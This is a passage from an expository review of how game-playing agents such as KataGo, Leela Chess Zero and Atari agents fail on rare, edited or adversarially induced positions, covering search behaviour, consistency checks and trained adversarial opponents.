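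He thinks the network has probably overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes are also fairly common in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. The gift is still strange because, as Tseng and colleagues point out, KataGo would gain nothing from it even if superko did not apply.

In the Dota 2 example, the designers could fix the missing shrapnel zones by adding an input. The KataGo network already receives the superko rule as an input, but its training games rarely penalised it for ignoring the rule in this shape.

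More search makes the gift attack less effective. Wu describes the gift as a blind spot in both the priors and the value estimate, but one only two or three moves deep, so search can soon reach the position where KataGo cannot recapture. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo at 1 visit, but human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. The capture of a ring can be many more moves away, so search has to go much deeper to find it.

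## How search treats moves the network thinks unlikely

AlphaZero-style programs mostly search moves to which the network gives a high probability, so even a very large search can miss a trap that depends on a low-probability move.

### The selection rule

Each simulation starts from the current position and works its way down the tree. At every position it passes through, it follows the move with the highest score

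$$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}.$$

- $Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, from the point of view of the player choosing it.
- $P$ is the move's prior.
- $N$ is the number of simulations that have already passed through the current position.
- $n$ is the number of those simulations that tried this move.
- $c$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

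The second term is an exploration bonus that grows as the search continues without trying the move, so a long enough search would visit every legal move. But the bonus is proportional to the prior, so the search can end long before it would first visit a move with a very low prior.

Since an untried move has no average value, the program has to assume one. Suppose that $c=1.5$, the leading move has $Q=0.6$, and the program assumes that an untried move is worth 0.5. If we ignore the leader's own bonus, the search first examines the untried move when

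$$0.5+1.5\,P\sqrt{N}>0.6,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N>\left(\frac{0.1}{1.5\,P}\right)^2 .$$

This takes about 4,400 visits if $P=0.001$ and about 440,000 if $P=0.0001$. AlphaZero's training searches ran only 800 simulations per move, so they would not have examined either move.

These figures are rough lower bounds if $c$ is fixed. For example, if the leader has a prior of 0.9, its own bonus raises the first figure to about 6,100. A program may also assume a lower value for untried moves. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo starts from the average value of the current position and subtracts an amount that grows with the combined prior of the moves already tried. If that brings the assumed value down to 0.4, the search doesn't try the move with a prior of 0.001 until after about 17,800 visits.

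Some programs increase $c$ during the search, which shortens the longest delays. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the formula for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero:

$$c=1.25+\ln\left(\frac{N+19{,}653}{19{,}652}\right).$$

$c$ is still close to 1.5 after 4,400 visits, so the first figure hardly changes. But it rises to about 3.1 by 105,000 visits, which is when the move with a prior of 0.0001 would now get its first visit.

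### Why one visit may not be enough

The first visit gives the search only the network's evaluation of the position immediately after the move. If that evaluation is 0.8, the search returns to the move at once. If it is 0.5, the move still looks worse than the leader, and its bonus has halved because $n$ has risen from 0 to 1. The search then doesn't visit the move again until $N$ is four times as large.

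With $c$ fixed at 1.5 and $P=0.001$, the move gets its $k$-th visit after about $4{,}400\,k^2$ simulations, so a search of one million simulations visits it 15 times.

Those 15 visits are too few if the move works only because of a second unlikely move later on. If that second move also has a prior of 0.001 and the values are the same as before, the search won't try it until the first move's branch has had about 4,400 visits. Reaching that many would take about 88 billion simulations in total, and still more than a billion with MuZero's growing $c$.

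The search also uses the network's priors to choose the opponent's moves. A program can therefore play a move that allows a strong reply it has hardly examined, even if it would easily find the right defence once the opponent had played that reply.

### Random noise in self-play

The random noise that AlphaZero adds to the priors in self-play can shorten these delays at the root, the position actually on the board. Suppose that the noise makes up a quarter of each prior and happens to give 4% of its total to a move whose ordinary prior is 0.001. The move's new prior is

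$$0.75\times0.001+0.25\times0.04\approx0.0108 .$$

Under the same assumptions, the search now first examines the move after about 40 simulations instead of 4,400. In a search of 800 simulations, the move gets about four visits even if it keeps looking slightly worse than the leading move. This is enough to discover a move whose strength shows immediately.

The program adds noise only at the root, so noise seldom helps deeper in the tree, where the opponent's unlikely replies keep their low priors. Adding noise everywhere would give these replies more visits, but much of the search would then go to bad moves and the average values would be less reliable.

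Noise also applies to a deeper position once it becomes the root, but this happens only if the players make the moves that lead to it. In the opening, a move with four visits out of 800 has a 0.5% chance of being played, so a line that requires three such moves would come up about once in eight million games. Later in the game, AlphaZero always plays the most visited move, so a move with four visits would never be played.

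### Lee Sedol's move 78

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, played five games against Lee Sedol, a Go professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first three. In the fourth, it held a strong position for the first half of the game, until Lee played an unexpected move in the middle of the board at move 78. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records that AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move and resigned after 180 moves.

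Google, DeepMind's owner, reported that Lee's move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. It gave the same figure for a celebrated move by AlphaGo in the second game, where it specified that this was the chance of a human playing the move. The figure for move 78 may mean the same thing, so it isn't necessarily the prior that AlphaGo used in its search. If it was, a search with the settings in the example above would have needed about 440,000 simulations to examine the move once.

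A low prior could explain why AlphaGo allowed the move, but not why it answered badly, because by move 79 Lee's stone was already on the board and the search no longer had to find it. According to 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo*, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the program registered its mistake only around move 87.

AlphaGo therefore misjudged the game for about eight moves after move 78. The search may have neglected other important moves that followed, or the program may have misjudged the positions they led to. Either would produce the same late reaction, so move 78 is weaker evidence about low priors than the 1-in-10,000 figure makes it seem.

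### Plaskett's Puzzle

Plaskett's Puzzle shows more clearly how a search can neglect the winning move. It is a chess endgame study, a composed position with a hidden solution. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it at a tournament in 1987 before Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, succeeded.

White has to force checkmate while giving up a knight and then a newly promoted queen. In the intended solution, Black defends by underpromoting two pawns to knights. The original position contains an error that lets Black escape the checkmate, although White still wins. In a corrected version, White can force mate in 15 moves.

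In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) gave the corrected puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish found the mate after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions, while Leela had not found it after 60 million.

Leela examines far fewer positions per second than Stockfish, so the raw counts are not a fair comparison. Maharaj and colleagues adjusted for this using the engines' speeds in a computer chess tournament. By that measure, Leela had about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish and still failed.

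Stockfish also leaves moves that look unpromising until later and searches them less deeply. The checkmate is 29 half-moves long, but Stockfish found it only at a nominal depth of about 40, probably because it had placed White's knight sacrifice near the end of its list of moves. As the search gets deeper, however, Stockfish returns to lines it had cut short.

Leela's visits went mostly to the wrong first move:

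| White's first move | Prior | Share of visits | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight check on f6 (wins) | 7.40% | 0.36% | 4.86% |
| Knight capture on e3 | 15.75% | 92.35% | 3.01% |

The capture had about twice the prior of the winning check but received more than 250 times as many visits. The check's prior of 7.40% was also high enough for the search to try it almost immediately, so its low visit count must have had other causes.

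Part of Leela's network predicts how many moves remain in the game. Leela evaluated all of White's moves as losing, and in such positions it favours the move with the longest predicted game, which here was the knight capture. The winning line also looked poor almost to the end, because White falls behind in material and the benefit appears only when the search covers the whole checkmating sequence.

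When Maharaj and colleagues played the winning first move, Leela found the mate after searching about 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela's network therefore guided the search very efficiently once it was in the right branch.

In the failed search, only about 216,000 positions followed the winning move. If that move's share of visits had stayed at 0.36%, Leela would have needed to search about 1.5 billion positions to give the branch 5.5 million. The share could have changed as the search continued, so this figure only illustrates how much extra search the poor allocation could require.

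Maharaj and colleagues suggest that a broad, efficient search may still be the most robust way to build a chess engine. A single puzzle is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially a puzzle composed to mislead strong players. They also tested only one Leela network, and later networks may do better.

### When search reaches positions the network misjudges

Extra visits do little good if the network makes the same mistake in every position they reach. Suppose that a branch has true value $V$ and the network's estimate in its $i$-th position is $V+b+e_i$. Here $b$ is an error that all the positions share, and $e_i$ is an error that varies from one to the next. After $m$ positions, the average estimate is

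$$V+b+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}e_i .$$

If the varying errors are as often positive as negative, the last term shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows, but the shared error $b$ stays the same. Silver and colleagues' argument that errors cancel over a large subtree therefore applies only to the varying errors.

Search corrects a shared error when it reaches positions where the network no longer makes it, or where the game has ended and the rules determine the result. This is why a little search largely stopped the passing attack on KataGo, where the loss is only two moves away. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attacking program won every game when KataGo did not search, but only 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. A version of the attack that used more compute to simulate KataGo's search still won 88% at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16.

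The loop attack is much harder to stop this way, because KataGo can misjudge the ring in position after position until the capture is close.

The loop adversary won nearly all its games against KataGo at ordinary search settings. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo far more search while keeping the adversary at 600 visits per move. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at one million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

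The fall from 82% to 72% is small enough to be chance in samples of 50 games. KataGo also ran 1,024 parallel search threads at ten million visits, compared with 10 at one million, and more threads tend to weaken play for a given number of visits. The adversary's win rate was still clearly lower than at ordinary settings, but KataGo lost most of its games even with these very large searches.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

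### A billion visits in one position

A larger search could lower the adversary's win rate without helping KataGo judge rings, because it might make KataGo less likely to build them or make its moves harder for the adversary to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore tested KataGo on fixed positions in which a ring was already in danger.

A Go expert on the team selected ten positions from games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. The table shows how often different amounts of search ranked a winning move first.

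| Visits | Positions solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

So search can correct the error in many positions. But the earlier adversary had trained against KataGo only up to 256 visits, while the final version had trained against up to 131,072. In each of five positions taken from games in which the final adversary beat KataGo at one million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits, about a hundred times the search used in typical tournaments between programs.

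The final adversary seems to have learned to set deeper traps. The researchers compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 of the earlier version's wins against KataGo using much less search. KataGo's last chance to save itself came an average of 8.36 moves before the capture against the final adversary and 6.36 against the earlier one. If each player has ten plausible choices per move, two extra moves multiply the number of lines by 100.

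The positions also seemed more complicated, with more moves for KataGo to consider. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes KataGo more robust but cannot remove the weakness alone. The small sets of hand-picked positions support that conclusion, but they don't reliably show how much search KataGo needs for an average ring.

### Search inside a learned model

MuZero searches using a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, whereas AlphaZero's search applies the rules of the game. It encodes the current observation as a set of numbers, then predicts how those numbers change after each action, along with the reward, the priors and the value estimate. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi, but learning the model adds a problem for unlikely actions, because the model may predict their consequences wrongly.

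He and colleagues measured this in three simpler tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout. For each of many states, they listed every sequence of four actions, or eight in the pole task, and compared the total reward the model predicted for each sequence with the actual total.

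The model's error tended to be larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose, in all three tasks and at different stages of training. Even for the agent's usual behaviour, predictions were less accurate for steps further in the future.

Early models also made large errors when He and colleagues used them to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies in the pole and landing tasks. That makes improvement harder, since a search cannot identify a better plan if the model predicts the wrong reward for it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test there looked only five steps ahead instead of ten.

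The researchers then removed the priors' influence by giving every action the same prior. To test the model itself, they also replaced the value estimates with the results of random play inside the model. Search with equal priors failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much worse than the same search using the true rules.

He and colleagues found that restoring the learned priors helped. In the pole task, the priors guided the search towards sequences that the model predicted more accurately. With the priors restored and enough simulations, search improved on the policy network alone in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout.

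The neglect of unlikely moves is harder to fix in MuZero than in AlphaZero. A broader search takes more time in both, but AlphaZero still applies the correct rules to every move. MuZero uses a learned model instead, and a broader search makes more visits where that model is least reliable. A strong but unfamiliar move may therefore look bad even after the search examines it.

MuZero encodes the real position again on its next turn, which limits how long a prediction error can last. But if the agent has already allowed a decisive move, the correction may come too late. The tasks in He et al. had no opponent looking for such moves, so the results don't show how often this would happen to MuZero in Go or chess.

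## Testing agents on edited and constructed positions

Ordinary games rarely produce the situations in which these agents fail, so a tester who waits for a failure may have to watch millions of games. It is usually quicker to set up the situation by editing a position from a real game or constructing a new one.

### Changing one feature

A careful test has five steps:

1. Choose one feature of the state, such as the right to castle in chess.
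2. Change that feature and leave everything else alone.
3. Check that the new position is legal and that some sequence of legal moves leads to it.
4. Run the agent on both positions with the same settings.
5. Compare the result with a control, such as a similar edit that should make no difference.

Suppose White can save the game only by castling. If the tester removes the right to castle, White is lost, and the agent's value estimate should fall. A good control is a position in which White may castle but has no reason to, where removing the right should barely affect the estimate. If the estimate falls by the same amount in both positions, the agent has responded to the edit without accounting for how it changes the game.

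Editing a position is harder when the agent's input includes recent moves, because a tester who adds a stone to a Go board must also decide when a player placed it. That choice may affect the agent as much as the stone does.

The tester also needs to know the right answer, which is a problem when the agent plays better than any human. In some positions, a computer has worked out the result of perfect play. In others, nobody knows the correct evaluation, but the rules guarantee that two positions have the same one. In video games, testers often compare the agent with people playing the same altered game. (When Wu broke up rings of Go stones to see whether KataGo's error disappeared, he relied on his own judgement of simple positions.)

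### Chess endgames with known results

Endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them to check Leela Chess Zero's moves in endgames with three and four pieces. They tested every legal position in which a wrong move could change the result, more than 20 million positions. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so moves that only delayed a win were not counted.

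The table gives the results for a strong Leela network in the four-piece endgames.

| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
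| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, the network made a mistake in about one position in 430 without search and about one in 29,000 with search. A much weaker network from early in training made mistakes in 10% of the same positions without search and 0.8% with search.

The strong network's mistakes were more common in unusual kinds of position. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws. On its own, the network made mistakes in about 2% of the draws, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. When Haque and colleagues grouped positions from the same endgame by the number of moves to checkmate, the groups with fewer positions had higher error rates. This resembles Neumann and Gros's finding that error rises as positions become rarer in training. But a tablebase includes each position once, however often it occurs in real games, and Haque and colleagues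 had not yet counted how often these positions occurred in Leela's self-play.

For the same reason, the error rates do not measure how often Leela spoils endgames in real games. Many of the 20 million positions would arise only after very strange play.

A tablebase can also reveal cases where search leads an agent to a worse move. In one position, a pawn advance won and a king move only drew. The network gave the pawn advance a slightly higher prior, 35.6% against 34.8%, so Leela played the winning move without search. But the network gave the position after the king move a higher value, and with searches of up to 1,600 simulations Leela chose the draw. It settled on the win only after about 2,700 simulations, when the search was deep enough to confirm it. In another position, where the network and the shorter searches all gave the wrong move, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find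 the right one.

### Go endgames with known results

Go has no comparable tablebases, but a computer can solve some endgames exactly if safe stones divide the board into separate small fights. It finds the value of each fight, then works out which moves win the whole game.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, began with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White can win by half a point, and only one or two moves are correct. They also tested modified copies in which the fights were easier for the solver to separate, and larger sets of positions derived from these problems. The table gives the percentage of positions in which KataGo, using a strong network, chose a correct move.

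| Positions | Number | Network alone | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Later positions from perfect play | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, so a program that picked moves at random would also do better on them.

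A larger search did not always help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the success rate with the strong network first rose and then fell. In one modified problem, KataGo began to choose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It had given high values to both winning and losing moves, so the search had little basis for telling them apart, even with more visits. The original and modified sets contain only 22 problems each, so one changed answer alters the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and some of the fluctuation may be due to chance.

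Small error rates add up over a game. KataGo, using 500 visits, played the exact solver from the positions in the third row and kept its win in 90.8% of them. If mistakes were independent, a player who finds a correct move 98.3% of the time would make six such decisions without a mistake about 90% of the time.

The score also depends on what counts as correct. In 125 of the positions from perfect play, mathematical analysis shows that one kind of move improves the position more than any other. With 100 visits, KataGo preserved the best possible result in 97.6% of these positions but found a move of the best kind in only 85%. An agent that learns mainly from wins and losses gets little training signal to distinguish between two moves that both win.

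### Answers that must agree

Most chess positions are too complex to solve, but a tester can still find errors by comparing two positions that must have the same value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried four such comparisons on Leela Chess Zero:

- When a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
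- The evaluation should also stay about the same when the player makes the move that Leela itself recommends, because the estimate is supposed to assume the best play.
- Swapping the two sides completely, so that White has Black's position and Black has White's, should change nothing.
- If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, the board has no direction, so rotating or reflecting it should change nothing.

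The first three comparisons used 400,000 middle-game positions from games between strong players. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so the fourth used 200,000 randomly generated ones, with the same four pieces on each side. Leela ran 400 search simulations per position and gave each position a value from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table shows how often the values for a pair of positions differed by more than a given amount, after adjusting for any change in whose turn it was.

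| Comparison | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

If the two positions have the same true value $y$, and the agent gives them the values $v_1$ and $v_2$, then

$$|v_1-y|+|v_2-y|\ge|v_1-v_2| .$$

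The two errors therefore add up to at least the difference between the answers, so at least one error must be half that difference or more. If Leela gives 0.6 to one position and −0.1 to its reflection, at least one answer is wrong by 0.35 or more. This holds for any true value $y$, so the tester doesn't need to know $y$, but also can't tell from the difference which answer is wrong or whether both are.

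Some of these errors would lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

More search made such contradictions rarer. For recommended moves, the two values differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions with a single simulation, 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200.

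Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, with its search set so that it played about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network gave values more than 0.25 apart in 4.7% of the swapped positions and 2.8% of the forced moves. These rates are not directly comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win when it is only very confident, which exaggerates the differences. An older version with a hand-written evaluation was more consistent on most of the checks, but it had to search about 50 times as many positions to reach the same strength. When both versions searched equally far, the older one was no more consistent overall and was much less consistent on rotated boards.

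An agent can pass these checks and still be wrong. If a Go network overrates a ring of stones, it may overrate the ring's mirror image by the same amount. The design of the input can also make a check too easy. Leela's input marks pieces by owner, so swapping the sides probably leaves the input almost unchanged, which would explain why the network did so well on that comparison.

### Altered video games

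Video games rarely have solved positions or exact symmetries, so testers make a small change to the game and check whether the agent's score falls.

Witty and colleagues created unfamiliar states in Amidar in two ways. First, they let the agent take over a game partway through, after a human or a different agent had been playing, or after the agent itself had made 10 or 20 random moves. These states are reachable, but they can differ from the agent's usual states in many ways at once, so a failure does not show which difference caused it. Second, they changed one thing before the game began. They removed some enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a segment to the grid, filled in up to four segments, or started the player somewhere else.

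Filling in segments and moving the player hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still and often lost without completing any segments. In every kind of unfamiliar state, it overestimated its future reward. In normal games, its estimates were only slightly off, and were too low about as often as too high.

As a control, the researchers trained new agents on each altered version. These agents earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward in the version with segments filled in and 90% in the version with the player's start moved, so neither change had made the game much harder. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, so a low score in that version is poor evidence that the original agent failed to generalise.

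*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test to more Atari games by changing values in the console's memory during play. One was Pong, a simple form of table tennis in which each player moves a paddle up and down. The built-in opponent moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, so an agent can estimate where the ball is from the opponent's paddle.

An earlier study led by Delfosse had shown that agents learn to do this, because they played much worse when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues tested new agents by making the opponent stand still after returning the ball. This is legal in Pong, and a human opponent could do it, but the built-in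 opponent never does.

The table compares agents trained with PPO on the original games, agents trained on the altered games, and people who had practised only the original games.

| Game and change | Agent, original | Agent, altered | Agent trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
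| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, cars all one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Boxing, one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The Pong agent went from winning easily to losing badly when the game was altered. An agent trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the change did not make the game harder to learn. On the altered game, the original agent still did about as well as people, who were poor at both versions, but the change had hardly affected people's performance.

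This result supports the earlier finding that agents track the opponent's paddle, although a motionless paddle might also disrupt the network in some other way. A more direct test would put the opponent's paddle far from the ball and check whether the agent's own paddle went to the wrong place.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey. Removing the monkeys and their coconuts made this much easier for people. The agent scored zero in the edited game, but so did agents trained without enemies. Punching monkeys earns points in the original game, so the change probably removed the agent's main source of reward. The agents hadn't learned to reach the joey in either version. Removing the barrels from Donkey Kong produced the same pattern.

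The human scores come from as few as three people per game and vary widely. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a larger study in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, with about 130 people and 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores rose on the altered version in 13 games and fell in two. One of those two was Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, where the earlier study had found an increase.

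The agents did much worse. IMPALA, which coped best of the learning methods that work directly from the screen, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. In a wider test of about 30 alterations across 17 games, every kind of agent did worse overall, though IMPALA still averaged higher than expert human players.

The comparison between people and agents favored people. The researchers chose the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how an agent would respond to a typical change. People also played the altered version last, after the most practice, and could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were fixed. Still, these differences hardly explain why so many agents lost most of their score in games that had become easier.

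Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw screen were unaffected by changes of colour, as expected, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt their performance. Unfamiliar pixels alone therefore can't explain these failures.

### Constructed chess positions

An Atari agent's own play determines which positions it trains on, so its failures in an altered game could come from the positions it visited or from what its network can learn. Training an agent on a fixed set of positions makes it easier to study the network separately.

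In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer on more than 500 million chess positions from human games, each labelled with the move Stockfish rated best. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as two queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Pawn promotion can produce both in real chess, but neither appeared in the training data.

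The network did not use search, and the program did not prevent it from choosing illegal moves. The paper has seven test sets outside the training distribution and reports single-move results for the six in the lower part of this table.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
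| Puzzles with the removed features | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Chess960 is a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Except for the standard arrangement, its starting positions can't be reached in a game from the normal start. The last set of positions is even further from normal play, with up to 15 knights on one side, although promotion allows a side to have at most ten.

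The network had learned something general about how pieces move. In the puzzles with the removed features, its only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king from attack. It made this mistake in four of the 342 cases with a pinned piece.

The quality of the network's moves is harder to judge. In a puzzle, usually only one move is good, so agreement with Stockfish is strong evidence that the network chose well, and the unfamiliar pieces made little difference in puzzles. But a player with three queens may have many ways to win, and a move that differs from Stockfish's choice could be just as good. In the Chess960 positions, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. According to Mészáros and colleagues, neither program ever moved a pawn only one square in those positions, which left about 12 moves. A random choice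 from 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time.

Complete games give a better idea of how well the network adapted. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960.

This network learned by imitation and never played against itself in training, so the results are evidence about what a network can represent and extend to new positions, not about which situations self-play leaves out. A self-play agent might handle extra queens better, because it could have promoted pawns during training, or worse, if it had stopped playing lines that led to such positions.

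### Stones added to Go positions

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made much smaller changes to positions from real Go games. They added one or two stones that should not matter, usually inside territory one player already controlled, and checked whether the program then chose a losing move.

The researchers used KataGo with 800 simulations as an examiner to decide which stones didn't matter. A stone qualified if playing it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with a pass. The estimate for the edited position also had to stay within 10 points of the estimate for the original. An edit succeeded if the program under test chose a good move in the original position but, in the edited one, chose a move that lowered the examiner's estimate by at least 50 points. Because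 the examiner could also misjudge the edited position, the researchers made its search include the best move from the original position.

For KataGo's network alone, the researchers found a successful edit in 92% of games on average. When KataGo used 50 simulations, they found one in 68% of 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, or in 21% if they could add only one stone. A game counted if even one of its about 600,000 possible edited positions succeeded, so these percentages do not mean that most edits worked.

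Three amateur players checked 100 of the successful edits and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could always recognize the new move as a mistake when the network had played without search, but only 70% of the time when the program had used search, because its mistakes were subtler.

In one example, KataGo could capture a large white group, but after the researchers added two irrelevant stones, it saved four of its own stones instead. The added stones were also the latest moves in the game record, and Lan and colleagues found that the programs relied too heavily on the last move. They tested this by averaging the network's priors with the priors it gave when earlier moves were placed last in the record. On the AlphaGo Zero games, this reduced the attack's success rate against the network alone from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89%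 with two. Part of the failure therefore came from the order of the moves rather than the stones on the board.

Wang and colleagues object that the edited history implies a move KataGo would not have played. The edit adds one move for each side so that the same player is still to move. If it is KataGo's turn as Black, then in the edited history Black has placed a pointless stone or passed, and White has replied. An opponent could play White's added move but could not make KataGo play Black's.

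The objection limits what the experiment shows about KataGo's opponents, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found. But it doesn't make the chosen move any better. The positions are legal, and people who use KataGo to review their own games give it records that contain many moves it would never play.

They objected to Wang and colleagues' passing attack because it won only under computer scoring rules that count dead stones left on the board, whereas human players normally remove them before scoring. But the attack had one advantage over an edited position, because KataGo had chosen all of its own moves.

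## Training opponents to find failures

A tester who edits a position may create one that the agent's own moves would never lead to. Researchers can avoid this by training a second program, the *adversary*, to beat the agent under the normal rules. The agent being tested, the *victim*, stays fixed. A real opponent could provoke any blunder the adversary exposes in a normal game, and researchers don't have to guess beforehand where the weakness lies.

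### What a winning opponent proves

Computers can calculate exploitability, the best possible opponent's gain beyond the fair value, exactly in some small games, but not in Go, where nobody can find that opponent. A weaker opponent still gives a lower bound, because the best one does at least as well. If the agent plays strategy $\pi$ and gets an expected result of $u(\pi,\sigma)$ against some opponent $\sigma$, then

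$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)\ge v^*-u(\pi,\sigma).$$

Suppose that a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, there are no draws, and the players take each colour equally often. Any advantage of one colour cancels out, so the fair value $v^*$ is 0. An opponent that wins a fraction $w$ of its games leaves the agent with an average result of $1-2w$, which gives

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)\ge 2w-1 .$$

If an opponent wins 97.3% of its games, the agent's exploitability is therefore at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. An opponent that wins less than half of its games gives a negative lower bound, which is useless because exploitability is never below 0.

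The bound holds only if the adversary follows the normal rules. Kujur's attacker removed legal actions from the victim's options, so it does not give a bound.

Fixing the victim also turns the adversary's task into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. In a game where both players act at once, let $a$ be the adversary's action and $b$ the victim's. From the adversary's side, the probability of the next state $s'$ is

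$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

so the victim's habits become part of the environment. The adversary can learn them by trial and error. In self-play the other side would adapt, but a fixed victim repeats the same mistake for as long as the adversary provokes it.

### Simulated robots that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a two-legged runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up or touched the runner. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over.

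The runner's input included its opponent's joint positions. To test whether this information caused the falls, the researchers replaced it with fixed values typical of the start of a game.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Opponent's position hidden | 78% | About 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

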